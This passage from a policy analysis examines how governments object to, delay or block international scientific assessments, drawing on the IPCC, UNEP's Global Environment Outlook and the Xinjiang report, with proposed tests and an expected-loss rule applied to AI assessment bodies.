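A dispute outside science illustrates a purely reputational objection. In 2022, while the UN human rights office was preparing an assessment of China's Xinjiang region, China circulated a letter among diplomats in Geneva urging the office not to publish it. According to the Inquirer's *China seeks to stop UN rights chief from releasing Xinjiang report*, China argued that publication would increase politicisation, damage the office's credibility and harm its cooperation with member states. None of the reported reasons concerned an error in the assessment. The office released it anyway on 31 August, minutes before the High Commissioner's term ended, according to Agence Europe.

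A Chinese spokesperson then called the UN human rights office's Xinjiang assessment illegal because the office had neither authorisation from the Human Rights Council nor China's consent (Zhang, 2022, *UN's Xinjiang report 'coercive diplomacy'*). Acting without consent breaches a mandate only if the mandate requires consent. If it doesn't, the state is assuming it already has the veto it is asking for.

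Financial harm justifies at most a delay of hours, so that everyone receives the study at the same time and while markets are closed. If a study shows that a company's AI system helps novices make weapons, the company's shares may fall and its employees may lose their jobs. But if the finding is accurate, investors and customers are better off knowing it, and other people may be safer. If the finding is wrong, the state should object to the error, and the study should be corrected.

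### Four questions for sorting objections

Four questions help a body to tell a sound objection from a pretext:

1. Does the objection point to a specific passage?
2. Can the authors separate that passage from the rest of the study?
3. Would a milder remedy prevent the harm?
4. Would the state object equally to the same finding about a rival?

India's complaint about the glaciers does well on the first three tests. The 2035 date was one claim in a long report, and a correction would have settled the matter. China's letter fails the first test because it opposed publication altogether. A vague objection can still be sincere. An objection that a study exceeds the body's mandate can properly concern the whole study, and a government with few specialists may suspect that a chapter is wrong without being able to say where. The body should respond to a vague objection by asking the state for details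 and setting a short deadline.

Whether a passage can be separated from a study depends on the study's purpose. METR concluded that Anthropic's redacted passages had not greatly influenced its conclusions, so the public version could serve its purpose without them. A brief about a single unfixed flaw might contain little besides the sensitive details. Redaction would then leave almost nothing to publish, and a short delay in publication would be better.

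States already accept in criminal justice that they should try milder remedies before refusing. Under Article 72 of the Rome Statute, the treaty governing the International Criminal Court, a state that fears disclosure would harm its national security must first look for a way to cooperate. The court might get the evidence elsewhere, accept a summary or redacted version, or hold a closed hearing. The state may refuse only if such steps fail, and it normally has to give specific reasons. An assessment body can ask objecting states to make the same effort. If a state rejects every option except leaving the subject out, it was probably not worried about the detail it complained of.

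Asking whether a state would object to the same study of a rival is the most tempting test and the least reliable. It works well for embarrassment, since a government that welcomes a damaging study of a competitor has no principled objection to one about itself. It also works for attack methods, which are dangerous whichever company's system they target. But it fails for genuine secrets, because a state with a real intelligence source to protect would still gladly read about its rival's. The body could ask instead whether the state would accept the same redaction if its rival requested it on the same grounds. The glacier case also shows why the body should not rely on motive at all, since a biased objector can still be right. A poor answer is a reason to check the claim more carefully before acting on it.

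### When to hold publication

Some objections survive these questions and still can't be met by removing a passage. The body then has to decide whether to wait. A simple rule is to hold publication only if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the objection is sound, H is the harm that waiting would prevent if it is sound, and C is the cost of waiting. Readers bear the cost of waiting whether or not the objection is sound, so p does not reduce it.

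Suppose a state says that a paragraph in a brief on an AI breach describes an unfixed flaw, and that the fix will take three weeks. The numbers here are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. The body thinks there is a 30% chance that the state is right. If it is, publishing in full now would cause 80 units of avoidable harm. Each week of waiting causes 5 units of harm, because other companies go without the brief's warnings. Removing the paragraph would deprive readers of information worth 2 units, and if the state is right, attackers might still work out part of the flaw, causing 4 units of harm.

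| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Publish in full now | 0.3 × 80 = 24 |
| Hold for three weeks | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Publish now without the paragraph | (0.3 × 4) + 2 = 3.2 |

Removing the paragraph is much better than publishing in full or waiting. If the body could only publish in full or wait, it should wait, because waiting would prevent 24 units of expected harm and cause a loss of 15. Once the paragraph is gone, waiting would prevent only 1.2 units of expected harm for the same loss. The body should therefore apply the rule to whatever harm remains after milder remedies.

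If the paragraph could not be removed, the body could justify waiting up to 4.8 weeks (24 divided by 5) for a fix. Even if the flaw were certainly real, the limit would be 16 weeks, so a request for six months would fail however honest the state was.

Which reasons are legitimate depends heavily on what the body counts as harm. It should not count embarrassment caused by a true finding, because that would give states grounds to delay every unwelcome finding. Lost cooperation is harder to judge. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information if a safety institute mishandles their secrets, and that loss matters. But China also mentioned harm to cooperation in its letter, and counting such threats would reward the states that make them. A reasonable compromise is to count lost cooperation only when publication would break a promise of confidentiality.

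If a state claims that a passage could help someone start a pandemic, H is so large that the rule favours waiting even when p is tiny. That may be right for a laboratory method, but it also gives states a reason to exaggerate. The body should first ask biologists whether the passage adds anything to what is already public, and it can usually remove the method and publish the conclusion.

### When only the objector knows the facts

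When nobody else can check the facts, the state's own estimate of p is of little use, because a state that is only embarrassed by a finding would give the same estimate as a state that is threatened by it. In the invented example, if redaction is impossible, the body should wait whenever p is above about 19% (15 divided by 80), so a state that wants to bury a finding only has to persuade the body that p is above that level.

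Frequent pretexts would eventually hurt honest states too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four objections in every ten are sound. The body can't tell which ones, so it holds all ten studies. Other states notice and make 15 more unfounded objections. Only four in 25, or 16%, are then sound, so under the rule the body publishes all 25 studies on time, and the four states with real secrets lose their protection.

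Confidential review can test an objection based on secrecy, because someone other than the objector sees the secret. METR's review of Anthropic's redactions is a working example. The reviewers read the full text and, without revealing the redacted contents, published their judgement on the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing passages mattered to any disagreement.

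However, a reviewer may be less independent if it relies on the parties it assesses. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. The companies could redact that information but could not veto the report, and they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of that company's information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve working relationships. An assessment body that relies on governments for money or data would face similar pressure.

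Reviewing a state's objection raises a problem that reviewing a company's doesn't. Experts need a security clearance to read classified material, and the objecting government would normally be the one to grant it. That government could choose friendly reviewers and reject any from a rival. Experts from a third country that both sides trust might be acceptable for some secrets, but probably not for the most sensitive. Without clearance, reviewers can still check whether the disputed detail is already public, or ask the software's maintainer whether a fix exists.

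Published reasons make a weak claim more costly to invent. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for researchers who want to withhold dangerous material. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer has to record:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or restricted access would be enough
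- which level of disclosure applies
- when someone will reconsider the decision

The committee's members sign a public log entry stating what type of material is being withheld and when the restriction will be reconsidered. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and a second committee with at least half new members then decides. Navaie designed this process for researchers restricting their own results, and nobody has yet shown that it works between states. Still, a public entry reading "unfixed software flaw, review in three weeks" would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, and anyone could later check whether the flaw had been fixed.

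Someone must also settle disagreements between the state and the reviewers. During negotiations over the International Criminal Court, Human Rights Watch argued that the court should be the final judge of national security claims, so that states could not use secrecy as a pretext. EU judges can review a refusal to release documents. No court oversees the AI bodies, so an objecting state would have to accept the judgement of the body or of reviewers it had agreed to in advance.

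A penalty for unfounded objections would discourage pretexts. California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each false or misleading statement that breaks its AI law, but no AI panel can fine a government. A panel could instead publish a record of each state's objections and their outcomes, or refuse to delay a study for a state that had repeatedly objected without evidence. The penalty should apply only to objections made without evidence. If every failed objection were penalized, a government with three AI specialists might stay silent about a real mistake because it could not be sure of winning, while a large government could accept the occasional penalty.

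## What happens when every government must approve the text?

When every government must approve a text, delegates and scientists usually agree on one, and it is usually longer than the draft. But delegates sometimes cut findings that compare groups of countries, and in 2025 they failed to agree on any summary of a major UN environment report. Most of the evidence comes from the IPCC, where governments approve a short summary line by line but accept the long chapters behind it without editing them, so readers can usually find what the summary leaves out in the chapters.

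### How the IPCC approves a report

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to reduce emissions (mitigation). Each group writes a set of chapters and a Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps in an appendix to its governing principles:

1. **Scoping.** A meeting of experts drafts an outline. The member governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
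2. **Choice of authors.** Governments and observer organisations propose experts, and the working group's elected leaders select from the lists.
3. **Expert review.** Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments receive a copy for information.
4. **Government review.** Governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft and on a first version of the summary. Each government sends a single set of comments.
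5. **Last written comments.** Governments comment on the final draft of the summary before they meet.
6. **Approval.** Delegates meet the authors and agree on the summary line by line.
7. **Acceptance.** The working group accepts the chapters as a whole, as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account, without discussing each line.
8. **Endorsement and publication.** The full IPCC accepts the report. It can note disagreements but cannot change the summary. The IPCC then publishes the earlier drafts, the written comments and the authors' replies.

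The authors have some protection during the approval session. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, and delegates should consult the scientists in charge of each chapter to make sure that it is. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) explains that the scientists who chair the working group introduce any new wording. If a delegate wanted the summary to blame recent warming on the sun, the authors could point to the chapter and the chairs could refuse to introduce the change. The written rules don't give the authors a veto, so their strength lies in the consistency requirement.

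Requiring the summary to be consistent with the chapters keeps out false sentences, but it doesn't prevent governments from removing an awkward finding, because the summary is still consistent without it. A government that wants to soften the science will therefore find it much easier to ask for a deletion than for a change of meaning.

The summary can also affect the chapters. After the working group accepts the chapters, authors may make only minor edits and the changes needed to match the summary. They must list those changes in writing, so a government or a journalist can check whether the chapters have changed.

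No government has a formal veto. Under Principle 10 of the IPCC's procedures, members use their best endeavours to reach consensus. If they cannot, those who disagree with a report explain their views and can have them recorded, with scientific disagreements in the document itself and disagreements about policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair, has presented this principle under the heading "consensus may not always be possible". In practice delegates approve each summary by consensus, and dropping a disputed sentence is often quicker than recording who opposed it.

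The IPCC also has a lighter procedure for Technical Papers, which cover a narrow subject using material from its existing reports. Experts and governments have at least four weeks to comment on a draft, and governments then have at least four more to comment on a final version. The authors finish the paper with the IPCC's elected leadership acting as an editorial board, which can add a footnote if the text does not adequately reflect a differing view. Governments never approve or accept the paper. This procedure would be a closer model for the UN Panel's thematic briefs than line-by-line approval, although a brief about a new incident could not rely on material reviewed for an earlier report.

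IPBES, the biodiversity body, also has governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters. The main difference is that IPCC authors revise the summary in response to governments' written comments shortly before the meeting, while IPBES authors do not. Governments can send IPBES comments between eight and two weeks beforehand, but the authors use them only to prepare, according to the IPBES guide to producing assessments. IPBES delegates therefore arrive with objections that the text doesn't yet reflect, which probably leaves more to settle at the meeting.

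### How drafts change

Mach and colleagues compared the final text of all eight summaries in the IPCC's 2007 and 2013–14 assessments with the drafts that governments had received. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. In the later assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

Researchers counted 886 changes to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's writers made 598 of these before the approval session, while answering written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. Each change could have two purposes. Clarity and scientific rigour accounted for 38% of the purposes before the session but 23% during it. Relevance to policy rose from 6% to 15%, and more complete examples from 8% to 15%.

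These results suggest that governments can get most of what they want from a text by writing to the authors, without any power of approval. But the researchers were judging their own work. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the impacts summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Anyone can repeat the word counts, but the purposes assigned to the changes are harder to check, since an insider might record as "emphasis" a change that an outsider would call a government weakening a finding.

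Politically sensitive passages usually grew as well. The table gives word counts from Mach and colleagues for some of the most contested ones.

| Passage | Summary | Words in draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | Physical science, 2013 | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent pause in warming | Physical science, 2013 | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science, 2013 | 145 | 275 |
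| Global economic impacts | Impacts, 2014 | 113 | 259 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective | Impacts, 2014 | 445 | 593 |
| Box on the same subject | Synthesis, 2014 | 156 | 0 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation, 2014 | 677 | 233 |

The passage on cumulative emissions supports the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions if warming is to stay below a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved, according to *Changing climate change*. Critics of one figure objected that it focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The chapter's authors had seen hostile review comments and heard rumours of resistance, so they wrote the underlying text expecting a challenge. The finding stayed in the summary, but its text almost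 doubled in length.

A longer text doesn't prove that governments left a finding intact, because qualifications also add words. Other evidence suggests that approval doesn't always water down the science. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC technical summaries, policymaker summaries and newspapers. The policymaker summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the technical evidence but stayed within the accepted scientific range. Authors and governments produce these summaries together, so the comparison cannot show what governments alone contributed.

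It is also hard to tell who removed a phrase. A leaked draft of the IPCC's 2023 synthesis summary listed "vested interests" among the factors that limit climate action, but the final text does not mention them. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* reports a journalist's suggestion that those interests deleted the words. That may be right, but comparing the two versions can't show whether a delegate demanded the cut or the authors chose to make it.

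### Whose comments the authors accept

Written comments are better documented, because the IPCC publishes them with the authors' replies. For *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) collected all 4,954 government comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. IPCC authors changed the text in response to 31% of the comments the researchers analysed, and deleted something in response to 8%.

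Many of these changes were improvements. The United States, for example, asked why solar and onshore wind had similar capacity but different shares of electricity. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same capacity.

The academics responsible for a passage were more likely to accept a government's comment when some of them worked in that country. The estimated chance of acceptance was 43% when none of them did and 63% when about a third did. The estimated chance of a deletion also rose, from 4% to 8%. Crippa and Bayer think the academics are protecting their careers, because governments control appointments and decide which research to fund.

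The pattern is fairly convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Crippa and Bayer controlled for general differences between countries and between passages, but a country that is strong in one field might supply both good authors and good comments on that field, and the authors might accept the comments on merit. In a survey experiment, 167 IPCC authors judged invented comments labelled with different countries and showed no preference for comments from their own country. The sample was too small to rule out a modest bias, and in real reviews authors decide in teams.

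If the bias is real, it could arise in any body whose authors handle comments from their own governments, even where those governments have no right of approval. That includes the International AI Safety Report. Publishing the comments and replies would at least let outsiders measure the bias.

### What governments removed in 2014

The 2014 mitigation summary is the clearest case of governments cutting accurate material. During review and approval, it lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. The section on international cooperation lost two-thirds of its words. The summary's total length doesn't reveal these cuts, because it grew by 27%.

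Governments were then negotiating what became the 2015 Paris Agreement. The way a chart groups countries affects which ones seem responsible for emissions. The 1992 climate convention placed heavier duties on a list of developed countries. Readers of a chart sorted by income could conclude that some countries outside that list should now do more, and a government could expect its rivals to use the chart against it.

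Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had gutted the corresponding part of the summary, and thought "Summary by Policymakers" would be a better name for it. In *Science*, David Victor, a political scientist who helped lead the report's opening chapter, and two colleagues criticised the loss of the country groupings. Also in *Science*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators.

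All three men had worked on the report, so they were defending their own text or process. The word and figure counts confirm that the material disappeared, but they don't show whether governments were wrong to object.

Each country's emissions are facts, which in Edenhofer's comparison belong on the map. Grouping countries by current income, rather than by emissions per person or total emissions since 1850, is a choice that affects what a reader concludes. A government could fairly object to a figure that showed only one grouping. Printing several groupings side by side, or keeping the figure with a dissent note, would have been a milder remedy than removing the groupings and would have given readers of the summary more information.

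The full report was much less affected. Resources' *Understanding the IPCC* says the assessment's three full volumes largely succeed in synthesising the research accurately and objectively. But each runs to about 2,000 pages, so a minister's adviser who is short of time will probably read the summary instead.

An AI assessment could face a similar dispute. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report gives the American and Chinese shares of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers. If governments had to approve the Panel's text, either country might ask to remove such a comparison, and the Panel could not keep it just by proving that it was accurate.

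### When governments agreed on nothing

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published its main scientific assessment, the Global Environment Outlook, every few years since 1997, each time with a summary that governments negotiated line by line. For the seventh edition, governments reviewed drafts of the summary twice, in the winter of 2024–25 and again between August and October 2025, according to UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*. They then met in Nairobi for five days in late October to approve the summary but failed to do so.

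AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), which draws on minutes of the meeting, reports that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries disputed language on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The European Union, the United Kingdom and others criticised "diversion attempts" without naming anyone.

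Inger Andersen, UNEP's head, told AFP that the US delegation spoke only at the very end. Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED* reports that Robert Watson, a British scientist who co-chaired the assessment, told the BBC that the United States had skipped the meeting and joined by teleconference at the end to reject most of the report. Because the summary needed consensus, a state could block it without first proposing changes or answering the scientists' arguments.

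The objectors did not stop the assessment. UNEP released the full report, more than 1,200 pages by 287 experts, on 9 December 2025. It also published an executive summary in the authors' name, with a notice that the views were theirs and did not necessarily reflect UNEP's. In the summary, *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025) calls for governments to phase out or repurpose about $1.5 trillion a year in harmful subsidies, one of the subjects delegates had disputed.

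So a few states could in effect veto the negotiated summary, but not the science. Readers may even have got a blunter short text than delegates would have approved. But the assessment went without the governments' endorsement. At the UN Environment Assembly that same month, delegates could not agree on how to refer to the assessment and left it out of their decision on UNEP's medium-term strategy, although ministers welcomed its launch in their declaration, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

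The same disagreement over fossil fuels could explain both the missing summary and that omission. An approved summary might have helped get the assessment mentioned in the strategy, but delegates might have fought over the reference anyway.

### Is approval worth its costs?

Defenders of approval usually argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri told a UN climate summit in 2009 that the world's governments had approved the IPCC's latest report and therefore had "full ownership" of its contents. This is plausible, since a negotiator looks foolish disputing a sentence that their own government approved. But the argument has come mostly from IPCC leaders and authors, and nobody has compared similar reports with and without approval to see whether governments act on them differently. Taking part also doesn't guarantee lasting commitment. The United States sent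 540 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, more than any other government, and has since announced that it is leaving the IPCC.

There is better evidence that governments catch errors, though most of it concerns written comments. The American question about wind and solar power is one example, and 10% of the purposes behind changes made during the 2014 impacts session concerned scientific rigour. But line-by-line approval did not catch the IPCC's most embarrassing mistake, a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, because it was in a chapter, and governments accept chapters without checking each line.

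The best-supported part of the defence is that the chapters survive. Under the IPCC's rules, governments cannot edit them line by line, and the Global Environment Outlook came out in full even after talks on its summary collapsed. A body that let governments approve the chapters too would lose this safeguard.

The evidence for omission is also strong, but it doesn't show that heavy cutting is routine. For every 100 words that authors and delegates added to a summary, they deleted between 7 and 17 in six of the eight cases that Mach and colleagues studied. The figure was 33 for the 2014 mitigation summary and 47 for the 2007 summary on impacts, and both sessions were unusually tense. Counting words also misses material that authors leave out of a draft because they expect a dispute over it. If authors often do this, comparing drafts understates the loss.

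The claim that government approval makes summaries vague rests mostly on opinion. *Governmental Approval*, a study of the IPCC's procedure, repeats the complaint that summaries end up as generalities that nobody objects to. In *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, a former lead author of an IPCC health chapter suggests that authors may avoid clear statements after critical comments. Mach and colleagues found no consistent decline in readability. Four of the eight summaries became easier to read on a standard test based on word and sentence length. That test doesn't measure precision, however, so the claim may be true but is unproven.

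Nobody has measured how much long sessions exhaust small delegations, but the workload is heavy. The IPCC sets aside five to seven working days to approve a synthesis report. At the average length of the 2013–14 summaries, delegates would have to agree on roughly 1,500 to 2,100 words a day, and some sessions run into the night. The 2023 synthesis session ran from Monday to Sunday (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023). When talks split into side groups, a government with one delegate can attend only one at a time, and larger delegations can settle the wording in the others.

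Written comments seem to suit small states better than live negotiation. Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis and St Lucia all sent large numbers of comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, and St Lucia's did well even though few or none of the authors worked in the country. An official can write comments at home over eight weeks, without having to outlast a larger delegation in a late-night session.

### Could an annual report go through approval?

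The seventh Global Environment Outlook took more than three years, from the adoption of its procedures in September 2022 to its launch in December 2025, and an IPCC cycle takes about twice as long. The UN Panel has one year for each report.

If the Panel used the IPCC's minimum periods for the report it must present on 3 May 2027, it would need six weeks for expert review, eight for government review, eight for governments to study the final draft, and about a week for the approval session. That makes 23 weeks, with no time for revision between rounds, so the Panel would need a complete draft by about 23 November 2026. At the doubling rate the Panel has cited for software tasks, leading systems would be roughly one doubling ahead of the report's evidence by the time governments approved it.

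Governments could agree to shorter periods, as the IPCC's rules allow, but they would then have less time to check the text. IPCC governments are deadlocked over this choice for their next reports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

Even the lighter procedure for Technical Papers would slow the Panel's thematic briefs. Its two comment periods together take at least eight weeks. If the first had begun on 21 September 2026, the day the Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the brief would have come out on 16 November at the earliest. Governments would have had a chance to correct figures such as the number of agents involved, but other companies would have waited at least eight weeks for the Panel's account of how the agents got in.

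## Can states stop or delay a study before it is written?

States can stop or delay a study before anyone writes it by objecting to its mandate, outline, timetable or budget. Outsiders find these objections much harder to assess than changes to a finished draft. When governments cut figures from the IPCC's 2014 mitigation summary, researchers could compare the draft with the final text and count what was removed. They have no draft to compare if governments never commission a study or never agree when it should appear.

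### Six sessions without a timetable

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. As before, it plans three main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation. In earlier cycles, governments routinely accepted the timetable that scientists proposed, according to *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). This time they have failed to agree on a timetable at six sessions in a row, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026.

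Governments disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The stocktake will end at COP33, the UN climate summit in late 2028. Governments use it to guide their next emissions targets and decisions on climate finance.

At Hangzhou in early 2025, delegates approved the outlines of the three reports and let work go ahead with no delivery date. Scientists had to decide whether to volunteer without knowing when the IPCC would need them. At Lima that October, the scientists leading the work offered a compromise that would have moved approval of the impacts report from June to July 2028 and of the mitigation report from July to September, and lengthened the reviews, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. Several emerging economies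 still objected.

The next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, began with a dispute over whether to discuss the timetable. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had left it off the agenda because he saw no sign that governments would compromise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and Kenya among those who wanted to add it. Countries on the other side mostly backed Skea's plan for informal talks. So the states that wanted later publication were not always the ones delaying discussion.

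Skea set up a negotiating group on the second day in Addis Ababa, and by the end it had narrowed seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the dates. I counted how many reports would be out before COP33, assuming the summit is in November 2028.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
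| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Three |

Option 1 was the scientists' Lima compromise, and option 3 drew on submissions from Saudi Arabia and India. The talks overran, and delegates from smaller and more vulnerable countries had to go home. Skea suspended the session on the evening of 16 October without a timetable or a budget. The group of least developed countries, which wants the reports in 2028, supported the suspension because it did not want other countries to decide without its members. At Hangzhou, the remaining participants had made the final decisions after others left.

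The session resumed online on 1 December. In the early hours of 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and deferred the timetable to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March 2027.

### The case for 2028 and the case for 2029

The European Union, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in 2028 so that the stocktake can use them. Otherwise negotiators would have to rely mainly on IPCC assessments finished between 2021 and 2023. Ministers from 35 countries, mostly European and small island states, warned in an open letter that separating UN policy from the IPCC's evidence would weaken the global response, according to ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

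India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia are among the states that want more time. India says it is concerned about whether scientists from developing countries can take part properly, and that the IPCC does not exist to serve one review. Kenya also puts the representation of developing countries first. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions, which small government teams would struggle to handle. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* notes that the previous assessment cycle took nearly eight years, so a similar pace would end this one in about 2030. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them roughly three years under option 1.

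Governments were already discussing the mismatch between the IPCC's cycle and the stocktake in 2017. They considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with interim updates, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied the options could not agree on a recommendation.

Limited capacity is a fair concern, but it only weakly supports a delay to 2029. The least developed countries have the fewest experts to spare, yet they want the reports in 2028. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), Zambia suggested avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support, which would address the problem without missing the stocktake. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. The Lima compromise had already lengthened the reviews.

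Motives are harder to judge. Saudi Arabia and Russia are large oil and gas exporters, and a new report on cutting emissions would probably increase the pressure on them at COP33. Bianet (2026) published an opinion article by a long-time IPCC contributor who thinks the delay serves fossil fuel exporters and large emerging economies. He or she also suggests that rich countries gain, because a late impacts report would postpone new figures on the cost of adaptation. That is a guess about interests, and rich countries have pushed for early publication. Critics note that China and India run some of the world's most advanced climate modelling centres, which is a good reply to those two governments but not to Kenya.

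### The budget as a second place to object

Governments can also hold up a study by refusing to pay for it. IPCC authors work unpaid, but the IPCC needs money to hold meetings and help scientists from poorer countries attend. A budget that includes author meetings in a given year implies a timetable, so an argument about the budget easily becomes an argument about the timetable, and vice versa.

At the IPCC's October 2025 meeting in Lima, Saudi Arabia asked the panel to delete two paragraphs that took note of forecast budgets for 2027 and 2028, arguing that they would prejudge the timetable, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025). The IPCC's legal officer advised that noting the forecasts was part of the financial procedures and did not need consensus. After a long discussion, delegates kept the paragraphs and added a footnote saying that they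 did not commit anyone to future activities.

In early 2026, at a meeting of the IPCC's executive committee, working group co-chairs asked for reassurance that they could plan an author meeting for early 2027 before governments had settled the budget (IPCC, 2026). In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that putting off the timetable risked leaving the budget unapproved, and in Addis Ababa governments did not approve it. The warning can be read as a threat or as an accurate forecast.

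The December agreement provides about 10 million Swiss francs. Opponents of publication in 2028 had proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, a French diplomatic source told the press. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* reports that they gave up when a coalition from five continents opposed them and China joined the majority.

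They may still have got part of what they wanted. Governments postponed until March the funding for some of the meetings needed to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, citing Climate Home News. The IPCC announced that the agreement allowed work on all planned products to continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called that statement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

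I think the deadlines help explain why governments settled the budget but not the timetable. Without a budget, the IPCC's work would have been in jeopardy from 1 January, including work the objectors say they value. Failing to agree on a timetable has no similar consequence, and the delay helps anyone who wants the reports to come out too late for the stocktake.

### Who objected, and what the record shows

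The public knows who took which side mainly because Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service, has writers in the room. The IPCC negotiates in closed session, and by March 2026 it had not approved the minutes of its previous three sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the countries that spoke. Saudi Arabia objected to naming them or giving the number of speakers on each side, arguing that every member's view has equal weight. India said that under consensus it does not matter how many countries support a position, although it would accept verbatim transcripts.

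India is right about how a consensus decision works, but when minutes leave out names and numbers, readers cannot tell whether three governments or sixty are holding up a report. Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC author, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget* that it may be time "to declare that most agree and who blocks".

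Disputes over outlines leave slightly more evidence, because the outline is itself a text. Sometimes a state wants to add material rather than remove it. At Hangzhou, a few countries led by Saudi Arabia wanted a report on carbon removal methods to cover adding alkaline substances to seawater so that the ocean absorbs more carbon dioxide. Most governments thought it premature to give these techniques more prominence, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The dispute held up the whole report, and delegates approved its outline only eight months later, at Lima, after agreeing to hold a separate expert meeting on the subject.

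The IPCC's rules allow members to overrule a single objector on procedural questions. If members cannot reach consensus, Principle 10 refers them to the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies, which allow votes. Governments have not settled the timetable by vote. Some would certainly dispute whether a date with such political consequences is merely procedural, and a vote might cause members to leave.

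### When does a delay become a veto?

A delay works as a veto if it is longer than the time left between the study's completion and the decision it is meant to inform. Call that remaining time the slack, *s*, and the delay *d*. The study misses the decision if

d > s

Under option 1, the impacts report would come out in July 2028, about four months before COP33, and the mitigation report in September, about two months before. Option 3 would delay the impacts report by nine months and the mitigation report by ten, so both would miss the summit. That amounts to a veto over their use in the stocktake, even though the IPCC would eventually publish them in full. Option 2 would delay the impacts report by two months, which is still in time for COP33, and the mitigation report by five, which is too late.

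The rule applies whatever a state's motive for delay. Kenya may want more time only so that its scientists can contribute, but the reports would still miss the summit. A good reason for delay can justify missing a decision, but the body should then acknowledge that it will miss it.

Readers need time to absorb a study, so it can be delayed less than the dates alone would allow. If governments need two months to study the mitigation report, option 1 leaves no room for delay.

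The body also has to specify which decision it means. The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments discuss the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even option 1 would deliver only the physical science report by then. India pointed out that, according to Skea's own paper on the options, publishing all three reports in time no longer looked feasible. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed a timetable that would have released all three between February and April 2028. Supporters of option 1 are therefore relying on the political negotiations in November. That weakens their case somewhat, because two reports would miss the expert discussions either way. But ministers make the decisions in November, and the next stocktake will not finish until 2033, when an impacts report from April 2029 would be more than four years old.

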